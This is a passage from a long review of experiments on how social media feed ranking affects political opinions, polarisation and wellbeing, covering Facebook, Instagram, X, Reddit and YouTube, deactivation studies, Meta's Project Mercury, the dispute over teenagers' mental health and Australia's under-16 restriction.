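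A ranked feed can affect what people see even after they turn it off, because they may still follow accounts they found through it. Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts that all post equally often, and two of them belong to political activists. Activists write 5 percent of the posts in her chronological feed. She switches to the ranked feed, where activists write 25 percent of the posts, and she follows eight more activists. When she switches back, 10 of her 48 accounts belong to activists, so they write 21 percent of the posts in her chronological feed.

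Turning ranking on raised the activists' share by 20 percentage points, but turning it off lowered their share by only 4. A researcher who recruited her after she had followed the new accounts, and then turned ranking off, would see only the 4-point drop and conclude that ranking hardly mattered.

### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their views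 on issues, feelings about the parties and political knowledge did not detectably change.

Two related experiments from the same project also found no detectable change in people's attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by Nyhan and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 23,377 Facebook users saw about a third less content from like-minded sources, along with less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side. The other experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds.

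The main criticism concerns the ranked feed used for comparison. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used separate Facebook data to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent after election day.

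This matters most for the findings on what people saw. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy material was 40.9 percent smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, without affecting the chronological feed, the gap under normal ranking would have been about 22 percent. But the election came almost halfway through the experiment, so the true correction is probably smaller. Bagchi and colleagues counted untrustworthy material differently from Guess and colleagues, and a surge in election rumours could have affected their 24 percent estimate. Ranking may therefore have reduced this material in normal times too, but by less than the published 40.9 percent.

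The criticism affects the results on attitudes less directly. If Facebook's usual ranking made people more hostile, a few weeks of unusually cautious ranking might have hidden some of the difference. The experiment can't show whether this happened. It also provides little evidence about the effects of turning ranking on, because most participants had probably had ranked feeds for years.

### Turning ranking on and off on X

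In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could study both without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users, about three quarters of whom used the ranked feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The main results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, after an average of seven weeks.

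Gauthier and colleagues had some people keep their existing feed and others switch. This let them measure the effect of turning ranking on among 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and of turning it off among 3,759 who had been using the ranked one. The table shows both effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the political measures mean more conservative or more pro-Kremlin views.

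| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| All opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Giving priority to Republican issues | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Finding the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

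Chance could easily explain all the figures in the right-hand column. In the middle column, only the effect on partisanship and affective polarisation was too small to detect.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 25 percent gave answers classed as finding the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change is modest, but large for seven weeks of using a different tab in the same app.

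The part of the experiment that tested switching off had about three times as many participants as the other part. Its estimates are precise enough to rule out a return of 0.12 standard deviations towards liberal views, so the lack of change is not a result of too few participants.

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3 percent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common, while posts by news organisations were 58 percent less common, much as Efstratiou and colleagues found in feeds from earlier that year.

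Larger increases in conservative posts did not produce larger changes in opinion. Among Democrats, ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, but their opinions hardly changed. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinion, although the conservative share of their political posts rose only from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. The sample was too small to compare these groups reliably, but the pattern suggests that the posts persuaded people who were already open to them.

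### Why switching off did not reverse the change

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because of whom people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Those who switched ranking off kept following the accounts they had picked up earlier.

The researchers then compared the two groups' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks with ranking would have seen 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts if they had switched back than those who had never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. This is good evidence that ranking also changes the chronological feed, although it comes from the small share of participants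 who installed the recording software.

It is less certain whether these accounts explain why the opinions lasted, since an opinion can also persist by itself. Someone persuaded by a post about Ukraine in July may still agree with it in September without ever seeing its author again. To separate the explanations, researchers could turn ranking on for several weeks, turn it off again, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the participants.

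The people who began the experiment on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and were older, more educated and more interested in news than those who began on the ranked feed. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who want control over their feeds might also differ in unmeasured ways that affect how they respond to ranking. Many of them had probably used the ranked feed before. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that the experiment doesn't show how the feed affects someone new to the platform.

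It also does not show that engagement ranking inherently favors conservative content. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in the same article, argues that the feed promoted whatever held attention, which happened to be conservative content in the United States in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. X has rewritten its ranking system since then, so the current feed's effect could differ in size or direction.

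### Raising and lowering hostile posts

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of post on X.

The 1,256 people who completed the experiment were Democrats and Republicans recruited in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile, and made up about 11 percent of what people saw.

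After three days with ordinary feeds, the researchers pushed hostile posts far down the page for a random group for a week, and that group saw 91 percent fewer of them than its control group. In a parallel experiment, the researchers added about 11 hostile posts a day that fitted the reader's own politics, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23 percent.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is about as large as the one American society goes through in three years. Both results were only just statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts caused them. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were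 giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Anger and sadness also changed by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no difference in emotions after the experiment. They surveyed people the next day, so the change in feelings about the other party may also have faded soon afterwards.

The experiment shows that a ranking system could make partisans more or less hostile, but not how much hostility X's usual ranking had added compared with a chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile posts got no more than other political posts. Engagement ranking might therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

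### Bridging-based ranking

Instead of only pushing hostile posts down, a platform can use bridging-based ranking to raise posts that both sides like. One simple version multiplies a post's approval rate in each group:

bridging score = approval among group 1 × approval among group 2

Suppose 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve of a post mocking a Republican senator, while 45 percent of each group approve of a post about repairing a local bridge.

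| | Average approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|
| Mocking the senator | 50% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Repairing the bridge | 45% | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20 |

Ranking by average approval puts the senator first, and bridging puts the repairs first. With bridging, the platform doesn't have to decide which posts are true or civil, but it does have to decide which divide matters. A post that both parties like may still be unfair to a group that belongs to neither.

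### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five feed rankings meant to be less divisive on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The team invited proposals from researchers, chose three, and added two of its own. A browser extension changed the feeds of people in five random groups, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The analysis includes 9,386 people.

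| Ranking | What it did | Detectable drop in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | Yes, 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No |
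| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | No |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed | Yes, 0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Each ranking was estimated to reduce polarisation, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance, so we can't conclude that the two successful rankings are better than the other three.

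"Bridging" also covers different methods in this experiment. Only Diverse Approval was designed to find posts that both sides would approve of, and it used a language model's predictions instead of real people's reactions. The two "uprank" versions scored the tone of the writing. The experiment therefore gives some support to a feed that favours constructive posts and ranks toxic ones lower, but little to bridging in the strict sense.

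The overall effect was to narrow the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees on the feeling thermometer. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the narrowing in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge came from people cooling towards their own.

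People also became slightly more trusting of others in general, but their support for political violence, their empathy for the other party and their knowledge of the news did not detectably change. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Most of this came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because they replaced posts from accounts people had chosen with posts from strangers. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation without detectably worsening people's experiences.

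People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's existing ranking evidently did not maximize the time people spent there, at least on desktop computers. This weakens the argument that a company must lose its audience if it makes its feed less divisive.

The effect on polarisation calls for caution. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten main outcomes, so one or two could easily have passed the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, and they report only that this result passed that threshold. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but many removed it within a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The experiment also didn't change feeds on phones, so many participants probably saw the new rankings for only part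 of their time on social media, which would make the measured effect smaller.

### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments in 2025 on the idea that YouTube's recommendations trap people in a "filter bubble" of agreeable videos or lead them to ever more extreme ones. Nearly 9,000 people watched real videos on a site the researchers had built to look like YouTube. The researchers gave some people balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, and found limited effects on their policy opinions.

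This is evidence against the claim that a short run of slanted recommendations converts people. But participants used an unfamiliar site briefly, and couldn't build up subscriptions over months as they might on YouTube. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that much of a feed's influence comes from the accounts people start to follow, short experiments like this would miss that influence.

### Reconciling the results

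| Experiment | Platform | Change | Opinions | Feelings about parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Off for three months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | On for seven weeks | More conservative | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Off for seven weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
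| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts lowered or added for a week | Not a main outcome | Warmer or colder by 2 to 2.5 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five new rankings for several months | Not a main outcome | Slightly less polarised |

The findings on political opinion are consistent with each other. Turning ranking off had no detectable effect on opinions on Facebook, Instagram or X. Only Gauthier and colleagues tested turning it on, and they found that opinions shifted on X. Nobody has run the same experiment on Facebook or Instagram, so we don't know whether X is unusual. It may well be, since X is more political than most platforms and its feed already included posts from strangers.

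Feelings about parties are harder to explain. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such feelings are too rigid to change in a few weeks, but Piccardi and colleagues changed them in one week. A better explanation may be how much hostile material each experiment added or removed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of it. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, attacks on opponents were only somewhat more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so someone who switches between two such feeds still sees many attacks. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, similarly attributes the difference between its result and Meta's to the Meta experiments having tested other kinds of feed.

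Gauthier and colleagues' result for partisanship and polarisation has a margin of error of about ±0.035 standard deviations, so a change as small as the one Stray and colleagues found could have occurred on X without being detected.

The length of the experiments explains less of the difference in their results than one might expect, because the shortest field experiment found a clear effect and a three-month one found none. Exactly what researchers asked participants matters more. Milli and colleagues measured people's immediate reactions to each tweet, which may not accumulate into lasting dislike. The Bluesky users with the engagement feed thought their own side had become more hostile, which is a belief about other people rather than a feeling of their own.

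Gauthier and colleagues note that people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. They suggest that quitting a platform can affect people's politics where switching off ranking does not, because quitting also cuts people off from the accounts they have come to follow.

### How much extreme material people see

Ranking has little opportunity to radicalise people who rarely see extreme posts. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that public debate greatly exaggerates how much false and extreme material the average person sees. Americans guess that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Around the 2016 election, untrustworthy sites received only 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites. On YouTube, 6.3 percent of users accounted for about 80 percent of exposure to extremist channels in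 the second half of 2020.

Budak and colleagues also think demand matters more than algorithms. Only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels, and many viewers reached those channels through links on other sites or because they already subscribed. In one audit, bots that started with real people's viewing histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations ended up watching videos that were less partisan than the ones the people watched.

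The newest results from the Meta project support this account. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cut of about 70 percent in exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of it.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls this good science but warns against reading too much into it. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), he points out that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, so the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a person viewed each day. Fact-checkers also had to catch a source twice before it counted as untrustworthy. Researchers have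 estimated what fact-checkers missed in only one area, COVID vaccines, where unflagged misleading posts had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. The comparison group also had the emergency ranking that Bagchi and colleagues criticised.

A low average can also hide a badly affected minority. For the most exposed 2.5 percent of American accounts, nearly 6 million of 231 million, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. Budak and colleagues accept this point and recommend that researchers and companies focus on these users. Many of them sought out the material, but ranking may still be partly responsible, because a feed might have helped create the interest that later led them to search.

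Their case also covers only false and extremist posts, whereas the posts that moved opinions on X were mostly ordinary political ones. A conservative activist's post about inflation, for example, is not misinformation just because it persuades someone.

### Effects on creators and whole networks

Every experiment in the table changed individuals' feeds while creators carried on as before, which is the limitation Constantin pointed out. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this is why weak effects on individuals can coexist with serious effects on the overall supply of information.

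On a hypothetical network, 10 percent of posts would be hostile if no feed had ever been ranked. After years of ranking, creators have learned to make 20 percent of their posts hostile, and the ranked feed shows hostile posts more often than others.

| | Hostile share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed on a network that never had ranking | 10% |
| Chronological feed on today's network | 20% |
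| Ranked feed on today's network | 30% |

An experiment that switches individuals between today's two feeds finds a difference of 10 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 20 points, but the experiment misses half of it because the control group is exposed to that half too. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the Meta experiments in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, and Budak and colleagues acknowledge that social media could make news producers more sensational or partisan.

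The argument also applies to improvements. Stray and colleagues expect a less divisive ranking to do more good if a platform gave it to everyone, because calmer users would share calmer posts, and politicians and journalists would have less reason to provoke. Some of the team are now building such feeds for Bluesky and related apps.

However, an experiment's inability to detect an effect is not evidence that the effect exists. Creators might respond less than Clementson fears, because many post for friends or out of conviction. They might also learn to imitate whatever a new ranking rewards, for example by spreading a false claim in a compassionate tone. The Polish party's shift towards negative posts can't show how large the effect is across a network.

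To measure it, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities whose members mostly follow each other, then study what people post as well as what they believe. Australia's bill might do some of this for them. If it passes and many users turn off personalised recommendations, Australian politicians and publishers who post mainly for a local audience will gain less from posts designed to rank highly. Researchers could then compare their posts before and after the change with those of similar accounts in countries without such a law.

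## Effects on wellbeing

A change to someone's feed can worsen her mood without changing her political views. Researchers have mostly studied effects on wellbeing by paying people to leave a platform, and much less often by changing how it ranks posts. Someone who quits Instagram loses its ranked feed, but also her friends' photos, the adverts and an easy way to pass the time. If she feels better afterwards, any of these losses could be the reason.

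### Mood, life satisfaction and mental disorder

"Wellbeing" can mean at least three things. Momentary mood is how a person feels right now. Life satisfaction is how a person judges their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. A mental disorder, such as depression, is a set of lasting symptoms that makes ordinary life difficult, and diagnosing it requires a clinician.

Parents of a newborn may be tired and irritable most evenings, yet more satisfied with their lives than ever. A man with severe depression may laugh at a video of a dog on a skateboard and still be just as depressed.

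Mood, life satisfaction and mental illness are different things, but people often cite a study of one as evidence about another. Milli and colleagues' finding that ranked tweets made people angrier, for example, concerns momentary mood. It can't show that ranking makes anyone less satisfied with life or mentally ill. Evidence about disorders is especially scarce. When Luisa Fassi and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of social media and adolescent mental health in 2024, only 11 percent of the results came from clinical samples. Most of the rest came from symptom questionnaires that ordinary teenagers had filled in, where a high score is a reason to see a doctor but not a diagnosis.

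### Paying people to quit

In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Their results, published in 2020, cover about 1,600 people. Deactivation improved an index of happiness, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and similar measures by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Text messages asking people how they felt at that moment showed no clear improvement.

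*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger pair of experiments, run before the 2020 presidential election as part of the same project with Meta that tested chronological feeds. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks. They paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a study about quitting. The results therefore show the effect of five extra weeks away. At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, which is closer to a summary of recent moods than to a measure of life satisfaction or a diagnosis.

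| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where the median user would end up | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Reduction in daily use of the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of that time that went to other apps | About three quarters | All of it |

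On average, these changes are equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is about 22 percent as large as the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram result about 15 percent. The Instagram result is less certain, because it missed the planned threshold for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

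People who gave up Instagram spent just as long on their phones, partly on apps such as TikTok and YouTube, according to the last row of the table. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with whatever people used in its place. If TikTok were as bad for people as Instagram, swapping one for the other would have no effect, however bad both were.

In seven earlier experiments, including the one in 2018, people gave up social media for at least a week. Estimates of the improvement in wellbeing ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations, and the largest came from a study of 140 people. The average, weighted by precision, was 0.11, so the newer and much larger experiments suggest a smaller benefit than the earlier ones did.

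None of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking, and one study suggests that a platform can lower wellbeing without it. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had access with students who did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. At that time it had no news feed, and students looked at each other's profiles one by one.

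### Meta's unpublished study

Meta ran its own deactivation study, known internally as Project Mercury. It reportedly began in 2019 to examine how the apps affected polarisation, news habits and wellbeing (Morris, *Allegations against Meta*). The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The filing alleges that Meta then ended the study and later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

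Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to the filing, the objection inside the company was that the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had tainted the results. This worry is reasonable, because someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better after quitting, and so report feeling better in a survey. Researchers can't give anyone a placebo version of quitting. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having their comparison group quit for a week too, though they acknowledge they couldn't rule it out.

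At least one Meta researcher disagreed with the company, writing that the Project Mercury study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Insurance Journal does not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, and the underlying documents were not public when it reported the filing. Independent researchers found an effect in the same direction, so Project Mercury adds little to the evidence about Facebook's effects and matters more as evidence of what Meta knew when it spoke to Congress.

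### Experiments that changed the feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from one random group of users and some negative posts from another, in an experiment with 689,003 people. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. They wanted to know whether emotional contagion, the spread of emotions from person to person, could happen through a network without people meeting face to face.

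People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, but only by about one word in every thousand. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt, and a woman whose friends all seem gloomy may keep quiet about her holiday out of tact while feeling as cheerful as before.

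The experiment became notorious because Facebook had not asked these people for permission. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) objected that such research manipulates content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for participants. They instead observed a random sample of Twitter users, which avoids the ethical problem but gives weaker evidence of cause, since people may follow others whose moods already resemble their own.

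Most later ranking experiments that asked about wellbeing detected no change, including the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. Ranking does seem to affect mood while people scroll, as Piccardi and colleagues found, but not for long.

These experiments could easily have missed small effects. If leaving Facebook improves people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, merely reordering its posts might improve it by, say, 0.02. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 80,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that, and the X experiment had fewer than 5,000.

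The best evidence on how ranking affects people who are already ill comes from their own accounts. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 21 adults who said they had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants had theories about how their feeds worked, but they couldn't clearly connect what they did on an app with how the feed changed or how they felt later. When asked to design a better platform, they wanted ways to explain why they had engaged with a post, to limit how much they consumed, and to tell the feed directly what to show. Workshops with 21 people can't show how often ranking makes anyone worse. The participants' difficulty would also make surveys less accurate, because people who can't tell how a feed affects them can't report it accurately.

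Milton and colleagues add that many people with a mental illness can't simply quit social media, because it is their best source of support. Quitting may therefore not help them, even if it helps people on average.

### The dispute over teenagers

In several Western countries, teenagers' mental health has declined since the early 2010s, when smartphones and social media became part of their daily lives. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a major cause, especially for girls. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replied in Nature in 2024 that most of the evidence consists of small correlations, and that young people who are already struggling may use the apps more or differently.

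The findings of major reviews are mixed. In 2022, Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies and found that heavier users tended to have slightly more depression and anxiety, but also slightly better social wellbeing. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. For a 2025 consensus statement, Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to assess 26 claims. The panel largely agreed that mental health had declined and that heavy use is correlated with problems such as poor sleep, but considered the causal evidence more limited. In *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, Nowak (2026) likewise describes a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents.

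The two sides disagree partly about how much correlations can show about harm. Allcott and colleagues tested this by using their own data to estimate the effects of Facebook and Instagram as a study without random assignment would, first by comparing different people and then by following the same people over time. Both methods produced estimates that differed unpredictably from the experimental result and sometimes pointed in the wrong direction. This weakens Haidt's case where it relies on correlations, and equally weakens the argument that the harm must be small because the correlations are small.

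Xinhua's *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (2026) describes a University of New South Wales survey of Australians aged 10 to 15 and their parents, conducted in late 2025. Children who had started using social media younger reported more anxiety and depression, while having an account was more weakly linked to these symptoms. The headline suggests that starting late may protect children, but the survey found only a correlation. Parents who keep a nine-year-old off TikTok probably differ from other parents in many ways, and those differences could also explain the result.

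Experiments would give stronger evidence, but the largest ones recruited only adults. The closest evidence is for women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram, more than twice the improvement in any other group. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance, so it needs repeating. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, distress on a similar measure rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The ratio of these two figures, nearly a third, is not an estimate of how much of the rise Instagram caused, because the experiment measured the effect of one woman leaving for five weeks while her friends stayed, and the rise took place while a whole generation joined.

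### How an average can hide serious harm

Both sides could also be right about different teenagers. Suppose 1,000 teenagers get a new feed, and researchers measure their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after.

| Group | Number | Change for each person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmed | 20 | −3 | −60 |
| Slightly better off | 200 | +0.3 | +60 |
| Unaffected | 780 | 0 | 0 |
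| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 on average | 0 |

Suppose that, in a country with a million teenagers, engagement-ranked feeds slightly improved the moods of 200,000 but made 20,000 much less satisfied with their lives, perhaps lowering their ratings from 7 to 4 out of 10. If the gains and losses cancelled out, a study of the average would correctly report no effect. Most people would still not think that the slightly better moods made up for the harm to the 20,000.

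Researchers could measure how widely the scores spread, since a feed that harms some people and helps others widens that spread. But in this example, a standard deviation of 2 would rise only to about 2.05 (assuming the changes were unrelated to how satisfied people were to begin with), an increase few studies would detect.

An experiment is much more likely to detect the harm if it studies the people most at risk. If all 20 affected teenagers were among 100 with a history of eating disorders, average satisfaction in that group would fall by 0.6 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment with about 350 such teenagers would probably detect that drop. But giving people already at risk a feed that might harm them is ethically problematic, so researchers would do better to test a safer feed against the participants' existing one, as TikTok did with its safeguard.

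Experiments have produced conflicting results about who is most affected. The 2018 Facebook experiment found that quitting helped people more if they had been unhappier at the start, while the larger 2020 experiments found no such difference. None of these experiments is likely to have included many people in crisis. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the 2020 study, and a girl who spends her nights watching videos about self-harm may not respond to a survey invitation.

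An average effect of zero can also hide large benefits. A feed could make 20 isolated gay teenagers much happier and slightly bore 200 other people, and the gains and losses would cancel out in the average.

### Australia's under-16 restriction

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$54.6 million. The law doesn't penalise children or their parents.

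eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the Australian online safety regulator's first evaluation, compares answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave before the law took effect and about three months later. Hancock's laboratory at Stanford helped to design it.

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

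Sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing did not detectably change. When asked directly, 65 percent of the children said the law had not affected them, 20 percent reported a negative effect and 12 percent a positive one.

We can learn very little from these results about whether leaving social media helps children, because so few left. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a separate study of 408 adolescents, led by the University of Newcastle in Australia. More than 85 percent of the under-16s in that study were still using restricted platforms after three months, some through fake accounts or someone else's.

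Suppose losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, more than leaving Facebook did for adults in 2020. Since the share with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points, the average across all the children would rise by only about 0.01. The smallest change in an average score that eSafety counted as statistically significant was 0.09, so its survey would not have detected the improvement.

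The evaluation also lacks a comparison group of children who could keep their accounts, so it is hard to separate the law's effects from seasonal ones. The children did more homework after the law took effect, for instance, but the first survey ran into the start of the summer holidays. eSafety plans to follow families for two years, and tighter enforcement would make the later surveys more informative.

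### Using an app that one wishes nobody had

Some answers did change in Australia. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 percent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These answers are relevant to how quitting together differs from quitting alone, which an experiment on individuals can't test.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes people who use a platform only because others do, and who would prefer that it didn't exist. The same researchers called this a collective trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). As more people join, those who stay out miss more jokes, plans and gossip. Eventually staying out becomes worse than joining, so they join too, although they were happier before the app arrived.

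To test for such traps, the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want in return for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They said they would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because exaggerating could lose them a payment they would have been glad to accept.

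On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok alone and $47 to leave Instagram. But when the question was about every participating student at their university leaving together, users would on average have paid $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram. The two answers fit on one scale if a campus without the app counts as zero:

| Situation of an average user | TikTok | Instagram |
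|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everybody else uses it, but she doesn't | −$79 | −$53 |

A student who would want $55 to give up TikTok would still be $24 better off if the app disappeared from campus. The $55 measures how much worse off she would be as the only one without TikTok, although economists usually treat such a price as a measure of how much good a product does. A company could observe only that she keeps the app and would want that price to give it up.

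This problem goes further than the one Kleinberg and colleagues described, in which people keep scrolling on impulse after they would, on reflection, have stopped. A trapped student may have perfect self-control and still conclude, correctly and after careful thought, that she should keep the app. Her considered preference about her own use would therefore be poor evidence that the platform is good for her, and someone would have to ask her about everyone's use to find out.

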